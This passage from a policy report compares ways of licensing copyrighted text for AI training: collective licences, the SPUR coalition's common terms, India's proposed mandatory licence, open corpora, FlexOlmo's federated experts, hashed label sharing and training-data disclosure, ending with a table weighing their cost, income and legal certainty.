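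Yahoo's signature is also weak evidence of demand, because the first buyer was an existing supporter. *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) lists Yahoo among the companies that the collective already represented in April. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI or Google agreed to pay.

AI companies may see no need to agree to a website's licensing terms, since a crawler can ignore them as easily as the site's robots.txt file. The founders of the Really Simple Licensing standard have a partly technical answer. The standard lets a website state its terms in a form that crawlers can read, and Veseling reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which handle traffic for many websites, have agreed to use it to validate crawlers. These companies could turn away a crawler without a licence, but that would not remove pages from Common Crawl's old archives or copies on other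 sites.

The collective's strongest position is therefore in retrieval, which is also what Yahoo is paying for. A search tool can log the pages it fetches, so the collective can count them. Training leaves no such record, so to share out a training fee, the collective would need a flat rate for each work or an estimate of each work's contribution, such as the Shapley value, which nobody can yet calculate at that scale. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, argues for a fee for the library behind the answers as well as for the articles that appear in them.

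Competition law is another risk, because publishers that fix a price together may be acting as a cartel. The law firm Crowell & Moring raises this risk in *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*, and also questions whether the licences are enforceable. Music has a precedent in ASCAP, which has operated under an agreement with the US government since 1941. A federal court can set ASCAP's fees when it and a customer disagree. The ILC's members, like ASCAP's songwriters, can still sell directly, so buyers have an alternative to the collective's price.

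The Copyright Clearance Center has sold companies a collective licence to use millions of works in their internal AI systems since mid-2024, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). It has also announced a licence for organisations that train models for outside customers, described in its *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing*. That licence would be closer to what a small developer needs. Digiday reports that the News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, has negotiated a template contract with the AI company Bria that lets smaller publishers earn money based on how often their content supports an answer.

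### SPUR's common terms

The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. More than 40 organisations joined in October, including The New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Tobitt's publication, Press Gazette, became an associate member.

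SPUR wants publishers to agree on standards for AI licensing, but each publisher would still sign its own deals. A standard contract could save both sides legal fees, which matter most to a start-up or a local newspaper. But it would not reduce the number of contracts a developer needs or set an affordable price.

Large publishers dominate SPUR's membership, so its standards may suit companies that already have content AI companies will pay for. The New York Times, for example, has a deal with Amazon that covers both training and the display of excerpts. SPUR's supporters can answer that technology companies would otherwise write the terms themselves, and that small publishers benefit from a contract that better-paid lawyers have already negotiated.

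### A licence that publishers cannot refuse

A mandatory licence would cover everyone, not only the members of a voluntary collective. Peukert proposes that a public authority or a collecting society sell developers the right to train on copyrighted web text for a regulated fee. An official body, like the one that sets some music royalties in the United States, would review the fee regularly using evidence of how much different kinds of data improve models. Larger AI companies would pay more, and small creators would receive a share without having to negotiate.

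The Indian government's working paper of December 2025 proposed a similar scheme. Developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and the owner could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue, but only once the model earned money. A government committee would set the rate, and a central body would collect the money and pass it on through copyright societies. Because access would have to be lawful, a developer would probably still need a subscription to a paywalled newspaper before training on it.

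The proposal has stalled. Members of the government's committee said a second paper would follow within two months of the first, but they had not prepared it by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, opposed the first paper and wanted a data-mining exception without compulsory royalties.

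The Delhi High Court also disagreed with the government's paper when it ruled in the summer of 2026 in the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that, in the court's view, developing language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources. This is a strong objection to requiring contracts with every publisher, but a much weaker one to a scheme with one licence and one payment. The government's more serious difficulty is political, because companies have little reason to support a law that would charge them for training if Indian courts let them do it without paying.

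Publishers' main objection to any mandatory licence is that they could no longer refuse, and so would lose most of their bargaining power. A fixed fee may also be wrong for years before anyone corrects it, and Chambers warns that rigid terms could hold back the market. Peukert replies that a patchwork of exclusive deals would do more harm to competition and diversity. (He discloses that he belongs to VG WORT and GEMA, German societies that collect royalties for their members.) His reply depends on exclusive deals being common, but the biggest news sellers have sold to several AI companies. He is more convincing on cost, since a small developer can't sign thousands of contracts even if every publisher is willing.

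The regulator would also need evidence of what news or books add to a model of current size, and no company has published any. Norway's government wanted the Mímir results as a guide to compensating rights-holders, but they would be hard to use for setting payments. If payments followed the test scores, newspapers would earn the most and novelists would earn nothing, because their books lowered the total score. The gain also nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral's weights, so the same archive would be worth much less to one developer than to another. A flat payment for permission avoids these problems but doesn't reflect how much the material improves the model.

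Neither kind of licence guarantees that the people who wrote the text are paid. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes an argument that training fees go to publishers and record labels, and that levies or residual rights might get money to creators instead. A residual right would let authors keep a claim to payment after selling the copyright. Forums raise the same question, because their users write the posts. Wührl and colleagues recall that after the programming site Stack Overflow announced an AI deal, some users began deleting their answers, and the site banned them.

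### Corpora that anyone may use

Developers owe no fee for text in the public domain or under an open licence. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled *The German Commons*, the largest open collection of German text, with the help of the German National Library. It has 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, each under a licence that allows copying, adaptation and commercial use.

Most of the text is old. Nearly half is news, almost all of it from historical newspaper archives, such as a German portal with issues from 1671 to 1994. Another third is a single collection of public-domain literature. The only present-day news comes from Wikinews, a volunteer site, and amounts to about 10 million tokens. Science makes up 0.5% of the corpus. Economics makes up 0.07% and consists entirely of notices inviting companies to bid for public contracts.

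The collection is also small by current standards. Soofi S, the German model described earlier, trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens of German text in its first phase, including repeated text, and the whole German Commons would have supplied less than a tenth of that. Gienapp and colleagues counted tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built for English and splits German words into more pieces, so the corpus contains fewer words than its token count suggests.

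In 2025, Harvard's library released nearly a million public-domain books, totaling about 242 billion tokens. Most had been scanned years earlier for Google Books. Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the work, but anyone who accepts the library's terms can get the same files. Like the German newspapers, these books are mostly old because copyright lasts so long. US copyright on a book from the 1930s can last 95 years, so a popular novel from 1936 may not enter the public domain until 2032, and German copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

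Public corpora can't include recent journalism, current textbooks or the work of most living novelists unless the owners release it. This affects model quality, because models trained on old text tend to do worse on modern text. Some openly licensed writing is recent, though. The German Commons, for example, has over 14 billion tokens of YouTube subtitles. Models trained only on open text have also performed fairly well for their size. Newspapers can release part of their archives too, as Austria's Der Standard did with reader comments.

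A government could pay publishers to make more of their text freely available. Taxpayers may object that a one-off purchase would also give the text to foreign companies that could easily have paid for it. The public would still get more for its money than if each university and start-up bought its own licence.

Open-licence labels are sometimes wrong. Gienapp and colleagues did not check each document's licence themselves but relied on libraries, universities, government agencies and other established providers. Using these sources reduces the risk of including mislabelled text but does not remove it.

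### Training without handing over the data

A national library or a publisher may be willing to let a model learn from its archive but not to hand over the files. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, designed FlexOlmo for this situation in 2025. The institute trains a model on public data and gives a copy to each data owner. Each owner uses its own computers to train an additional module, called an expert, on its private text, and sends back only the expert's weights. The institute adds the experts to the public model. When someone asks a question, a routing component selects which experts process each token.

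Data owners contributing to FlexOlmo can train months apart, whereas earlier federated projects, such as the one in which drug companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, need the owners to coordinate during training. An owner can also withdraw later, because the institute can remove that owner's expert without retraining the rest of the model.

The institute tested the design on 31 tasks and reported an average improvement of 41% over the public model it started from, and about 10% over earlier ways of merging separately trained models. The 41% figure probably overstates what the extra text contributed, because the combined model is also several times larger than the public one and had more training. The researchers used datasets that stood in for private archives, not text that publishers had withheld.

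FlexOlmo could make it easier to work out how much to pay each newspaper. A developer can run the model with and without the expert module trained on a newspaper's articles and compare the scores. This gives a leave-one-out value in minutes, without weeks of retraining. If two newspapers cover the same events, both values will still be too low, because removing one module leaves the other to supply the same information.

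The most serious objection is that anyone who receives an expert's weights can try to extract memorised passages from them. An owner can reduce this risk with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can change the weights, but it usually makes the model worse. Training an expert is also expensive. A hospital system or a large publisher could train one with billions of parameters, but a local newspaper lacks the chips and staff, so a university or the national library would have to do it for them.

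### Sharing labels for books that researchers own

Academic researchers often need labelled text, such as a novel with every character's name marked, to train or test a program. If the novel is in copyright, they cannot publish the labelled version, so many work only on nineteenth-century classics. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing the labels without the book.

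The person who made the labels runs each word through SHA-256, a function that turns it into a code practically impossible to convert back. They publish the codes in order, with the labels attached. Another researcher who owns the book runs the same function on their copy, lines up the matching codes and transfers the labels. The method allows for typing errors, missing words and different ways of splitting words. On *Frankenstein*, *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, it aligned 98.7% to 99.79% of tokens correctly when the two editions were similar.

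A thief could run every word in the dictionary through the function and match the codes to words. To prevent this, Amalvy and colleagues shorten the codes so that many words share each one. But a language model might still work out the text from context. With 256 possible codes and 50,000 words, each code would fit about 195 words. After "It is a truth universally", a model could easily pick the next word from those 195. One of the method's own repair steps uses a language model this way, to guess a missing word and check it against the code.

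The researchers reply that they never publish the text and that the method is meant to fail for anyone whose copy is too different. Shorter codes make guessing harder but alignment mistakes more likely. The researchers' legal argument is strongest for users who own the book. The method is useful for testing models on modern fiction, but it doesn't help a developer assemble a training corpus, because every user still has to buy every book, which also brings publishers a little money.

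### Making developers name their sources

Publishers cannot ask for payment if they don't know that a developer used their work. Wührl and colleagues trace much of the current protest to developers' secrecy about their training data. California and the EU already require developers to publish summaries of that data. A fuller list of sources would also help outsiders test whether private data gives a company an advantage.

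The researchers who tested GPT-4o on O'Reilly's books had to use publication dates to infer which books it had seen. With a list of the training data, they could have compared books in the corpus with similar ones outside it, and measured how often their test wrongly flagged a book. A researcher could also check whether a model that does unusually well on contract law was trained on a legal archive, and whether its rivals were too. But proving that the archive caused the difference would require the developer to publish an ablation or give an independent laboratory the means to run one.

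Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret, and that a list of sources would help their rivals and anyone who wants to sue them. Lawsuits are a greater threat to small companies, because a start-up may be unable to afford even a lawsuit it would win. A regulator could receive the full list in confidence and let approved researchers study it, much as courts let each side's experts inspect confidential evidence. Publishers would learn less from that than from a public list, but they could still ask the regulator whether a developer had used a particular archive.

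### Cost, income and legal certainty

The table compares the proposals for a start-up with little revenue and a publisher with a few thousand articles.

| Proposal | Cost to a small developer | Income to a small publisher | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective licence, such as the ILC's | Grows with revenue | Low, and depends on how often AI tools use its articles | Good for members' text, but only for the uses in the licence |
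| Common contract terms, as SPUR wants | Lower legal fees, but still a fee to each publisher | Depends on whether anyone wants its archive | As good as any contract |
| Mandatory licence, as India proposed | None before the first sale, then a share of revenue | Probably low, but it needs no buyer | High within the country that passes the law |
| Public corpora | No fee | None, unless a government buys the text | High if the licence labels are right |
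| FlexOlmo | The public model, plus whatever owners charge | Negotiable, but training an expert costs money | Good if every owner consents |
| Hashed labels | The price of each book | An occasional sale | Uncertain if someone can reconstruct the text |
| Disclosure | Low with good records, but it may attract lawsuits | None directly, though it helps in negotiations | Does not change what a developer may copy |

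A mandatory licence looks best for a small developer because it covers recent text and copyright owners cannot refuse it. But only a legislature can create one, and it would not protect a company abroad. A start-up in Bengaluru could train its model under an Indian licence and still be sued when it sold the model in the United States, where a court might apply a different rule to the model's output.

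Small publishers would receive modest sums under every proposal, and how many AI companies take part matters more than which proposal is chosen. A thousand licensees that each owed the collective $15,000 would together pay no more than the single $100 million company in the earlier example.

Most of the proposals also concern published text, while the clearest evidence that private data improves a model comes from hospital scans and drug companies' protein structures. A collective of newspapers cannot license that data, and an open corpus should not include patients' records. Only FlexOlmo's approach, in which the data owner trains on its own computers, could give a small medical company some of the benefit, and the hospital would still decide whether to give the company access.
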